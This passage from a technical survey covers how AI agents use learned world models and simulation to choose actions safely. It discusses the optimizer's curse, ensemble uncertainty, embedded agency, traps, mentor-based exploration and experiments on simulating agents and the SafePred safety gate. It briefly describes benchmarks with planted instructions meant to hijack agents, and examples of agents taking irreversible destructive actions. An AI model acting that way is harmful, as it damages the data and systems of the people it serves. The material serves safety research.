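The noisier the estimate, the further it moves toward *m*, which can change which action the agent chooses. For example, if *m* is 0 and τ is 1, an action with an estimate of 2 and an error of 1 has an adjusted value of 1, while one with an estimate of 1.5 and an error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 1.2, so the second is better. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, the order stays the same, but the agent no longer expects too much and may decide to do nothing.

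The adjustment is only as good as the prior and the noise estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the paper, raised this objection and added that the correction might hide old mistakes. The cleanup agent could base its prior on the results of past deletions, as long as the new deletion resembles them.

The agent can also retest the winning action with evidence that wasn't used to choose it. In the example with ten worthless actions, a second estimate with an independent error averages 0, which removes the apparent value of 1.54. The second test must also be independent of the model's mistakes, so another run in the same model is not enough. If the agent tests the runner-up and then the third choice until one passes, it is also selecting on the second test, and part of the overestimate returns.

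A world model can do well on a test of general accuracy and still be poor at predicting how the outcomes of different actions differ, which is what the agent needs to know. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, examined three world models of a simulated running robot. Vakalis could read the robot's current speed from each model's internal state, but the models' predictions of how an action would change that speed five steps later were worse than predicting no change. A general accuracy test would have missed this problem, because the predicted changes as a whole pointed in roughly the right direction.

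The same paper compared five sizes of another world model, TD-MPC2. All five predicted rewards well, but the robot performed worse with models that made larger errors about the effects of actions. The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards and the worst at predicting those effects, and the robot's performance collapsed when using it. Both results come from one simulated task, and five versions of a different architecture did not fail as severely. The results still suggest testing a model by carrying out the same actions in it and in a safe copy of the world, then comparing the changes.

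### Where the model has no data

Training has corrected most of the model's large errors where data is plentiful, but elsewhere the model may predict anything, and a few of those predictions will be far too favorable. A planner that looks for the highest predicted reward tends to find them, a problem researchers call model exploitation. For example, if the cleanup agent's learned model has no records of deletions on an unusual type of disk, it might predict that deleting there frees a lot of space at no risk.

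To detect such cases, designers train an ensemble, several models that start from different random settings and often see different samples of the data. The models tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. A common measure of model uncertainty is the standard deviation of their average predictions,

*u*(*s*, *a*) = std(μ₁(*s*, *a*), …, μ*ₙ*(*s*, *a*)),

where μ*ᵢ* is the average next state, or reward, that model *i* predicts. Each model in PETS also predicts a spread of outcomes, which represents chance. PETS runs its simulations through the different models and averages the predicted rewards.

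*MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from recorded data without further trials, instead subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*).

The designer chooses λ, which sets how much predicted reward the agent gives up to stay where its model is reliable. If *u* is an upper limit on the model's error, the method's policy is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that stays where *u* is small. In practice, *u* was only a rough estimate of such a limit. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the MOPO experiments used the largest random variation that any of the models predicted as *u*, and later work tried other measures.

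*MOReL* (2020) divides pairs of states and actions into known and unknown. In the model, any unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave, with a reward of −κ. This penalizes a planner for trying to exploit unknown pairs.

Disagreement can also determine how long a rollout should be. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) disputes the usual preference for short rollouts. When a rollout stops, the agent has to estimate the reward that would have followed, and these learned estimates tend to be too high. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, discounting reduces such an estimate to 95% of its value after five steps and to less than 1% after 500.

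Ni and colleagues trained 100 models and let each rollout continue until the models' disagreement passed a cutoff. When the cutoff was the highest disagreement in the recorded data, many rollouts ran for hundreds of steps, and the average score on 12 simulated robot tasks was 80.1. Lowering the cutoff to the 99th percentile shortened the rollouts and reduced the score to 45.1, and at the 90th percentile the score was 22.5. These agents had no penalty to correct the overestimates. The best method with built-in caution scored 83.6 on the same tasks. These results show that short rollouts need such a correction, and that long ones can work without one if the agent stops them in time.

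### When the models agree and are wrong

Suppose the cleanup agent has five learned models, all trained on logs from the years when the company backed up every disk each night. The backups have since stopped. All five models still predict that the agent can restore a deleted directory, so their disagreement and the penalty are both close to zero. Training each model from a different random starting point doesn't help, because they all learned from the same outdated logs.

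*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives a formula for disagreement among automated judges that also applies to world models. Suppose *J* models each make errors with variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. If the models have no other systematic differences, their expected disagreement, measured as a variance, is

σ²(1 − ρ)(*J* − 1)/*J*.

If the errors of *J* models center on zero, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the expected squared error of the models' average prediction is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*). For five models with σ² = 1 and independent errors, the expected squared error is 0.2 and the disagreement, measured as the expected variance of the predictions around their average, is 0.8. If the correlation is 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08 while the expected squared error rises to 0.92. An agent that treats agreement as a sign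 of accuracy would therefore be more confident in the second case, even though its average prediction is likely to be worse.

Errors can be highly correlated even among models that different teams built. *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyzed the errors of 17 models that answer questions about images and found that together the models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. The combined COVID-19 forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about 34% better than a simple baseline. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that it would have been 97% better if its members had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

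Disagreement between predictors may be far too small even when it rises in the right places. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied a MOPO-style penalty to real robots, using five predictors that share most of one network. When Singh tested the released system, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the disagreement had been the right size.

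Part of the cause was that the software started all five predictors from their average prediction at each new step, which erased their differences. Letting each continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. The shared network also limits what the predictors can disagree about. Their disagreement was too small by a factor that grew with the length of the rollout, so no single larger λ would correct it at every length. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each length corrected the share within one standard deviation but not the share within two, so large errors were still more common than the rescaled disagreement implied. Large errors matter most for a gate that blocks actions above a fixed level of uncertainty. Singh studied one robot, one gait and one dataset, and trained no policy, so the effect on an agent's behavior is unknown.

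Disagreement may not even rank errors correctly far from the training data, where the agent needs it most. When Vakalis tested a world model called DreamerV3, disagreement ranked errors well near that data but less well farther away.

### The average model or the worst one

When the models do disagree, the agent still has to decide what to do. Let *J*(π, *m*) be the value of policy π if model *m* is correct. An agent that averages over its models chooses the policy with the highest

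E*ₘ*[*J*(π, *m*)],

and an agent that guards against the worst model chooses the policy with the highest

min*ₘ* *J*(π, *m*).

Suppose the cleanup agent has five equally credible models of the server. As before, a good deletion scores 1 and a harmful one scores -100.

| Model | Chance that deletion does harm | Value of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| Third and fourth | 0.2% | 0.80 |
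| Fifth | 3% | −2.03 |

The five values average 0.27, so the first kind of agent deletes the directory. The lowest is −2.03, so the second kind leaves it alone. A penalty on disagreement falls between the two. The standard deviation is 1.15, so the penalized value of deletion is 0.27 − 1.15λ. The agent deletes if λ is below about 0.24, and at λ = 2 its estimate equals the lowest of the five.

Averaging gives the best expected result if the five models are equally likely and one of them is right. The worst-case rule doesn't need probabilities, but it is as prone to false blocks as Bengio and colleagues' cautious gate.

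The difference grows when the agent repeats the action. If it deletes 1,000 such directories, random variation mostly averages out, but the same model is right or wrong about all of them. The company has an 80% chance of gaining about 850 and a 20% chance of losing about 2,030. The average gain is still positive, at 273, but a company that could not survive the loss should not take the gamble.

Ni and colleagues show that too much caution can make an agent miss a better option. In their simplest example, an agent has 100 turns to choose between two options. Its data cover only the first, which gives a reward half the time. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always chooses the first option, even if the second is much better. An agent that averages over its models tries the second option briefly and keeps choosing it if it gives more reward. This agent loses a little reward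 when the second option is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

The advantage was smaller in Ni and colleagues' full tests. Their method, which averages and uses no penalty, had the highest score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. It did best with poor data or data that covered many situations. On the 12 robot tasks, adding a small penalty hardly changed the average score, while the largest penalty reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one task where a hopping robot learned from a narrow dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. They also tuned their settings for each dataset by running the policy in the true environment. This is common in this research, but an agent can't do it if its first mistake may be irreversible.

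The averaging agent in the two-option example can experiment because it loses very little on a bad turn. The cleanup agent cannot try a deletion to see what happens, but it can probe. If a probe revealed for certain whether the fifth model is right, the agent would delete only when that model is wrong. After subtracting 0.1 for the probe, the average value would be 0.58 per directory, compared with 0.27 for deleting at once and 0 for leaving the directory alone.

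## What an agent cannot simulate about a world that contains it

The cleanup agent can use a probe to find out which of its five models is right, if one of them is. But the agent is part of the world it models, and no amount of data will give it an exact model of that world. It also cannot recover from some mistakes, so it cannot learn by making them.

### A model that has to fit inside the agent

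*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. An exact model would also have to describe Emmy, and that description alone would be as big as she is.

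Like Emmy, the cleanup agent is part of the world it has to model. Its logs take up disk space, its scans slow down other jobs, and people store their files differently because they know it is there. It has to use a high-level model of directories and jobs instead of individual bits. Even if it knew the exact rules and starting state, it might not be able to work out what follows from them, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call logical uncertainty. For example, the agent could have the full source code of the monthly report and still not know which directories the report will read.

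### When every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian agent, like Bengio and colleagues' gate, updates the probabilities of its hypotheses as it observes more. Many guarantees for such agents, like the gate, require the true environment to have a prior probability above zero, a condition called realizability. An embedded agent can't meet this condition if its hypotheses are exact descriptions of the world.

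One guarantee about the agent's forecasts still holds. Let π(*h*) be the prior probability of hypothesis *h*, and let *h*(*e*) be the probability that *h* gives to a sequence of observations *e*. The agent as a whole gives *e* a probability of at least π(*h*)*h*(*e*). If we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the agent's total score therefore falls short of *h*'s by at most log(1/π(*h*)). With two hypotheses of equal prior probability, the shortfall is at most one bit, however long the agent runs. But this compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, which may all be poor.

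Suppose the cleanup agent cannot see a job's schedule and considers two theories, that the job writes to the directory on 20% of nights or that it does so on 80%. The job actually writes on a random half of nights. Each write multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% theory by four, and each quiet night divides them by four. With four more writes than quiet nights, the odds are 256 to 1. After 100 nights, there is about a 76% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one theory, although both are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect.

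Over a longer period, the agent would keep switching between the two theories. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) cites a 1966 result by Berk that probability can alternate forever between equally good approximations. If one false hypothesis predicts the data better than the rest, probability concentrates on it, but that hypothesis may still be a bad guide to the decision. A theory that predicts 29 quiet nights a month scores well even if it misses the one night when the report runs. The paper therefore recommends testing models in ways that go beyond Bayesian updating.

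Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, probabilities may not match real frequencies, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and the agent may misidentify causes. If such an agent estimates a risk of 0.5%, a gate can't assume the figure is accurate. In the gate designed by Akewar and Ranjan, a proposed world only has to be correct about the facts that determine safety, rather than describe the real world exactly. The β in their bound is the chance that no proposed world gets those facts right.

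Even an agent with unlimited computing power can have this problem. AIXI, an idealized agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. No program can compute AIXI itself, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that guarantees based on realizability do not apply in such a world.

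In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the history it has to explain. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the variant never learns that an environment is just repeating its last action back to it. However, they chose those sequences adversarially, and the variant might never choose one itself. A standard correction to its probabilities also lets it learn any deterministic environment that a program can compute.

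### Simulating oneself

Suppose the cleanup agent wants to predict whether the disk will be full on Friday. The answer depends on what the agent deletes before then, so it has to simulate itself, including the simulations it will run. If every simulation stops at Friday, the nesting ends, but each extra decision doubles the work unless the agent can reuse earlier results. An agent with one decision left does one unit of work. With two left, it does two units, because it also simulates the last decision. With three left, it does four, and with *n* left, it does 2ⁿ⁻¹. At one second per unit, the first of 20 decisions takes about six days. If the agent instead always looks a week ahead, the simulated agent on Friday looks ahead to the following Friday, and so on, so the simulation never finishes.

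Sometimes any definite forecast would be wrong because people react to it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of an unfinished road, where the builders read the map and then build a different route. The cleanup agent would face this problem if it posted a list of directories that it expected nobody to use, and the owners then started using them to prevent their deletion.

An agent that can predict its own choice also has trouble evaluating the alternatives. If it is certain that it will leave the directory alone, the probability of losing data given that it deletes the directory is

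P(loss and deletion)/P(deletion) = 0/0,

which is undefined. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent can take $5 or $10 and searches for proofs of what each choice would yield. With enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would yield nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is logically valid. Since the agent does take the $5, the statement "it takes the $10" is false, and in logic a false statement implies anything. A simulator can avoid this for the current action by inserting the action directly instead of predicting it, but it still has to predict the agent's later choices.

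The easiest way to end the regress is to limit its depth, so that the simulated agent acts without simulating anything. The forecast then describes a less careful agent than the real one. Another way is to replace the simulated agent with a coarse self-model, such as "it frees about 40 GB a day". This takes little compute, but the model stops being accurate if the forecast leads the agent to change its behavior.

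In theory, a reflective oracle removes the regress. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether another program will ever stop. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult it. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program will output 1, then do the opposite. Neither "yes" nor "no" can be right, so the oracle answers at random, and the program outputs 1 half the time.

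*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses such oracles to define a set of environments that includes the Bayesian agents reasoning about that same set. These agents can therefore assign each other's actual behavior a prior probability above zero. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to any computable game. Its results are limit-computable, meaning that a program's successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but call the agents' unlimited computing power a serious limitation. A real agent has to work with limited depth or a coarse self-model.

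### Agents that foresee their own mistakes

*Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that stop the regress after one level. A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent chooses among plans that its developer wrote and ranked. Before acting, each agent in the paper puts a clone of itself into a simulated environment, where the clone follows its highest-ranked options. The clone cannot simulate the future, so it does not make a clone of its own. The simulation ends when the clone reaches the goal or has a problem, such as missing a deadline, entering a forbidden state or looping back to a state it has already visited. If there is a problem, the agent searches the developer's other options for a way to reach a state from which the usual ranking leads to the goal.

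The work of following one clone through one future grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the work of searching for alternatives can grow exponentially.

Hübner and colleagues tested the agents on grids with a wall between the start and the target. The developer's rule was to move to whichever neighboring square was closest to the target, so an agent that only followed the rule got stuck in a loop at the wall. An agent that could simulate but not search foresaw the loop after 10 simulated states and never set out. Agents that could also search reached the target on all three maps. On the map with a straight wall, an agent that changed course as early as possible needed 15 moves and visited 8,414 simulated states, while one that changed course as late as possible needed 19 moves and visited 2,578. On the hardest map, every version visited more than 11,000 states. Removing the options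 to move north, away from the target, reduced the number of states visited by about 35%. The search visited about as many states as A*, a standard search algorithm, so the self-model did not save much computation compared with existing methods.

These agents had a perfect model of the grid. In a second test, walls appeared and disappeared at random, and the agent stopped simulating when the probability of the predicted future fell below a chosen level. With that level at 90% and a wall changing on about one step in ten, the agent crossed the grid in 30% of episodes. The other episodes timed out, which Hübner and colleagues defined as visiting more than 13,000 simulated states. An agent that made a random move whenever it foresaw a problem always got across, but took a longer route.

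Lowering the required probability to about 30% gave better results at that rate of change. When walls changed on most steps, a level of about 90% was best, mainly because the agent then simulated little and moved at random instead. Random moves waste only time on this grid, unlike random deletions on a server. Hübner and colleagues also note that an agent that searches for ten minutes does not observe its environment during that time.

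### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap in terms of regret, or how far an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy for the same environment would earn. Once an agent is in a trap, its regret grows in proportion to time, whatever it does next. For the cleanup agent, deleting the only key to the company's encrypted backups could be a trap.

Kosoy shows with a small example that no agent can avoid traps in every environment. In one environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 each time, and action *b* leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another, *a* and *b* are swapped. If an agent that knows nothing else first chooses *a* with probability *q*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *q* in the first environment and *q* in the second, so the risk is at least 50% in one of them. The agent can find out which environment it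 is in only by acting, and that action may put it in the trap.

An agent cannot find a trap by simulation if its model does not contain the trap, so it needs either prior knowledge or help to avoid it. If the model leaves out the link between the key and the backups, the deletion looks harmless in every rollout. An ensemble penalty does not help if all the models omit the same link. Kosoy likewise does not rely on training in simulation when the simulation does not capture the details of the physical world.

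Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped this assumption and studied agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning that their expected reward approaches the best still possible from their current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent in a trap meets it if nothing better is possible from there. They nevertheless proved that, unless the true environment offers nearly maximal rewards forever, such an agent will eventually, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, which means that it can no longer do anything that might destroy it.

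The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action. Suppose it tries one five times and then stops. There is another computable environment that has looked exactly the same so far but would give maximal rewards forever after a sixth try. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart and has to do well in both, so it must try a sixth time. The same argument applies after any number of tries. If a course of action that could destroy the agent stays available, and each try carries at least some fixed risk, the agent's chance of surviving approaches zero as the tries continue.

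An agent can avoid this result by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with one action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the action is never worth trying again. The agent may therefore miss a better reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider such caution reasonable where exploration could destroy the agent.

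### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent that does not explore needs another way to learn. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent selects its world models, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold *b*. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. The agent lets the mentor choose the next action if its models suggest that the mentor would do much better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

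Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened before, such as the loss of a backup key. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − *b*)/(*w*(μ_E)),

where *w*(μ_E) is the prior of a disaster model. This model matches the true world until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as *E* has not happened, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can favor one over the other. If *b* is high enough, the disaster model stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or lets the mentor choose.

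Nobody has to tell the agent that losing the key is bad, because it treats every unprecedented event this way. But the agent needs to be extremely cautious. If the disaster model has a prior of one in 10,000, keeping the probability of causing *E* below 5% requires *b* to be at least 0.999995. The agent will also avoid new events that would do good, unless the mentor causes them first.

The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, and that actual rewards always stay above a fixed positive level. The set of models must also include the disaster model. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is practical to compute only with very simple sets of models.

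### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's agent can delegate an action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Whatever the state, the advisor must never enter a trap and must have more than some minimum probability of choosing an action that is best in the long run. The advisor can otherwise perform poorly.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It repeatedly picks one at random according to their current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it treats the action as safe; otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls too low, which leaves a small chance of dropping the true one.

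Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy gives bounds for finite horizons. If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on total regret grows 1,000 times and the bound on the number of delegations about ten times, so the agent loses less per step and delegates less often. But increasing the number of hypotheses from 10 to 1,000 multiplies both bounds by more than 1,000 if everything else stays the same. The bounds also require finitely many states and actions, and the true environment must be among the hypotheses.

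### A situation the advisor has never met

Suppose the company installs a new storage system in which deleting one directory also destroys the backups of neighboring directories. Nobody at the company knows this, including the administrator who advises the cleanup agent.

Kosoy's guarantee assumes the administrator avoids traps even here. If the administrator deletes a directory on the new system, the assumption is false, and the agent may conclude that such deletions are safe. A sufficiently pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter's kind would probably not be the first to destroy a backup this way. It might leave the directory alone or let the administrator choose, but the safety theorem does not cover actions the mentor selects, so the administrator, as mentor, could still destroy the backups.

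In both methods, the mentor or advisor chooses an action instead of approving one that the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complex for them to think of, and may not recognize the danger when they see it. For example, an administrator might never write a script that deletes directories in a certain order, but might approve one. The methods' guarantees therefore do not extend to a gate that asks a person for approval. The off-switch game's guarantee does not extend to such a gate either, because it assumes that the person knows the action's true value.

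Later work tries to make the agent recognize unfamiliar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) showed that avoiding catastrophe is no harder than ordinary online learning if the agent has a mentor and local generalization holds. Local generalization is the assumption that knowledge from one state carries over to similar states, but less reliably as they become less similar. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this result to agents that must also earn high rewards. Its agent starts with no knowledge and asks for help when a state is unlike any it has seen. It can handle infinitely many states, which Kosoy's agent cannot. Over time, its average regret per step and its rate of asking approach zero.

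This regret compares the agent with the mentor, so a mentor who falls into a trap lowers the standard. Learning can also be very slow. The bound on total regret grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. To halve the bound on average regret per step, the agent needs 16 times as many steps if *n* is 1, and about 4 million times as many if *n* is 10.

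Whether the agent asks before acting also depends on how it measures similarity. If the new storage system looks like an ordinary disk in the directory listing, the agent treats the situation as familiar and deletes the directory without asking.

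## Experiments on agents that simulate before acting

An accurate prediction helps an agent only if the agent asks for it, reads it correctly and changes its action when it should. Researchers have tested language-model agents that simulate actions to choose a better one, and gates that use predictions to block harmful actions.

### Simulating to choose an action

Gu, Zhang and colleagues introduced the web-browsing agent WebDreamer in 2024. The agent proposes several actions, such as clicking different links, and an LLM describes what would happen after each. The agent then scores the predicted outcomes and takes the action with the best score. It doesn't need a specially trained world model, because a general-purpose LLM's training data already covers a great deal about how websites behave. SimuRA later divided the same loop among separate modules.

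A web page can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that an LLM reads and writes, but a typical click changes only a few elements. Many web agents therefore predict only the change, according to a survey by Li and colleagues. A cleanup agent's model would similarly predict which files disappear rather than the whole directory listing. In WebDreamer's experiments, plain-language descriptions of the change were about as useful for scoring actions in short simulations as predictions of the page's code. But the descriptions lost accuracy fastest as the agent looked further ahead, probably because they leave out the rest of the page, which the next prediction may depend on.

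Predicting the complete next state works well when the state is small and orderly. Li and colleagues cite *From Word to World*, a study of five text environments. In structured settings such as ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, world models predicted about 99% of single steps correctly. If errors are independent, a 20-step rollout at that accuracy has an 82% chance of being entirely correct, compared with 36% if each step is 95% accurate. The study also found that a text world model's usefulness depends on how complex the environment is and how much of the relevant behavior the training data cover.

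### Agents with an exact copy of the world

When an agent that simulates makes a bad choice, the simulation may have been wrong, or the agent may have used a correct one badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) ruled out the first explanation by giving agents a simulator that made no mistakes. They tested nine models that can process text and images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way to a target location, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban puzzles by pushing boxes onto marked squares. At each turn, an agent could act for real or try an action in a copy of the current environment.

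The experiment had three modes, shown in order in the columns of results below. In the first, the agent had no information about the simulator. In the second, it could use the simulator at any time. In the third, it had instructions to simulate actions before carrying them out.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional use | Success with forced use | Runs that used the optional simulator |
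|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | over 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

With the optional simulator, six models did worse on average, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models did slightly better. The published usage rates imply 684 runs per model in each mode, so a gain of one or two points could easily be due to chance, and even a four-point drop is not conclusive. Llama 4 Maverick's eight-point drop is less likely to be due to chance. When models were forced to use the simulator, average success fell for all nine.

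Simulation helped on some tasks. GPT-5 crossed the frozen lake in 77% of runs without the simulator, 89% when it could choose whether to use it, and 91% when it had to use it. But with the robot arm, forcing GPT-5 to use the simulator lowered its success rate from 19% to 9%.

The models that used the simulator most did not benefit most. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every run and had the largest drop, while GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of runs and did better than any other model.

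Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about images and let them use a video generator, Wan2.1, to see what a described change would look like. GPT-5 never used it, and five other models used it for less than 2% of the questions. Access to it hardly changed accuracy. This result is weaker evidence of how well the models use simulation, because Wan2.1 sometimes produced faulty images.

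### Why perfect predictions did not help

To find out what had gone wrong, Qian and colleagues read 60 cases in which the simulator had changed the outcome and sorted the causes into categories. GPT-4o then labeled the remaining cases. Its main label matched the human label in 49 of the original 60 (about 82%). In the successful cases, simulation mostly helped the agent plan or understand the current state. In the failures, agents often repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. Others misread the simulator's output. Qian and colleagues estimated that agents misused predicted rollouts about 15% of the time.

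Qian and colleagues conclude that agents' main weakness is in deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. Agents also tended to simulate only the option they already favored. A cleanup agent that simulates only a deletion will see that it frees 40 GB, but not that compressing some old logs would free just as much with less risk. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing them, as WebDreamer's loop does by design. They also suggest training agents with rewards for useful simulations and penalties for excessive ones.

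Runs that used the simulator more tended to fail more often. The extra simulations may not have caused the failures, since an agent may simulate more when a task is hard.

The experiment's turn limit may account for part of the harm. Each run ended after 15 turns, and in Qian and colleagues' published procedure, each simulation uses a turn. An agent that simulates every action once before taking it therefore has at most seven real actions. Under forced use, GPT-4o-mini averaged 14.4 turns and 12.3 simulations, which apparently left it about two real actions per run. Without the simulator, it averaged 9.3 turns, all of them real actions. Every model averaged more turns under forced use, though Qian and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between modes and did not consider the number of turns a main cause. A test in which simulations did not count toward the limit would show how much of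 the drop came from bad decisions and how much from lost turns.

### SafePred

A gate can take some of these decisions away from the agent. It determines when to make a prediction, and it can stop an action even if the agent would have ignored the warning.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built such a gate for agents that operate a computer. They describe an agent that considered changing the computer's system-wide Python version to set up a project. The change would have made the project run but broken system services that needed the old version, and the repair could have required reinstalling the system. A check based only on the current screen would probably have allowed the change.

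Before each action, SafePred gives an LLM the contents of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps. In a single response, the LLM predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, for instance whether it will create an obstacle that is hard to remove. It also lists the rules the action would break, and SafePred converts the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. SafePred doesn't simulate the individual steps that would follow the action, because Chen and colleagues consider multi-step predictions too unreliable when the environment can change or an attacker can interfere.

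They tested it with a GPT-4o agent on OS-Harm, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and WASP, a set of web tasks containing planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. HarmonyGuard, the strongest alternative on most measures, checks the agent's output against written rules without forecasting.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
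|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The agent completed more tasks with SafePred than without it, so it did not become safer just by stopping work. In one case, an agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. SafePred predicted that another attempt would achieve nothing, and the agent changed its approach. In another, the agent was about to type a made-up password into a system prompt. After a warning, it stopped and waited for a person to enter the real one.

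These results are weaker evidence for foresight than for checking actions in general. The largest gain in rule-following was on WASP, and Chen and colleagues classify all of its attacks as short-term risks. A gate can often recognize a planted instruction with little need to predict what comes later. Foresight should matter most on the 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues classify as long-term risks, such as those that could lead an agent to write insecure code or grant overly broad permissions. The agent followed the rules on 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred.

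The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on the long-term tasks as 35%, the same as its rate for the whole benchmark. But SafePred's results on the other 56 tasks imply that the correct figure is 25% (11 of 44), compared with 10 tasks completed without a guardrail. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast, the counts returned to 41 for safety and 10 for completion. We would expect this if the forecast helped, but the difference is only three tasks in safety and one in completion.

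Chen and colleagues also had several guardrails label each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time. HarmonyGuard and the classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, neither of which forecasts, were right 89.5% and 89.4% of the time. The classifier also had fewer false alarms than SafePred (2.5% against 4.5%). SafePred's larger advantage in the full test may therefore come in large part from the explanations and revised plans it gave the agent.

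The checks nearly doubled average token use on OS-Harm, from about 133,000 to 248,000. Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, on larger models' responses to OS-Harm tasks. With it, the agent followed the rules on 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%, about as many as with no guardrail. Because the training material came from the same benchmark, the result is weak evidence of how the smaller model would do elsewhere.

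### DreamGuard

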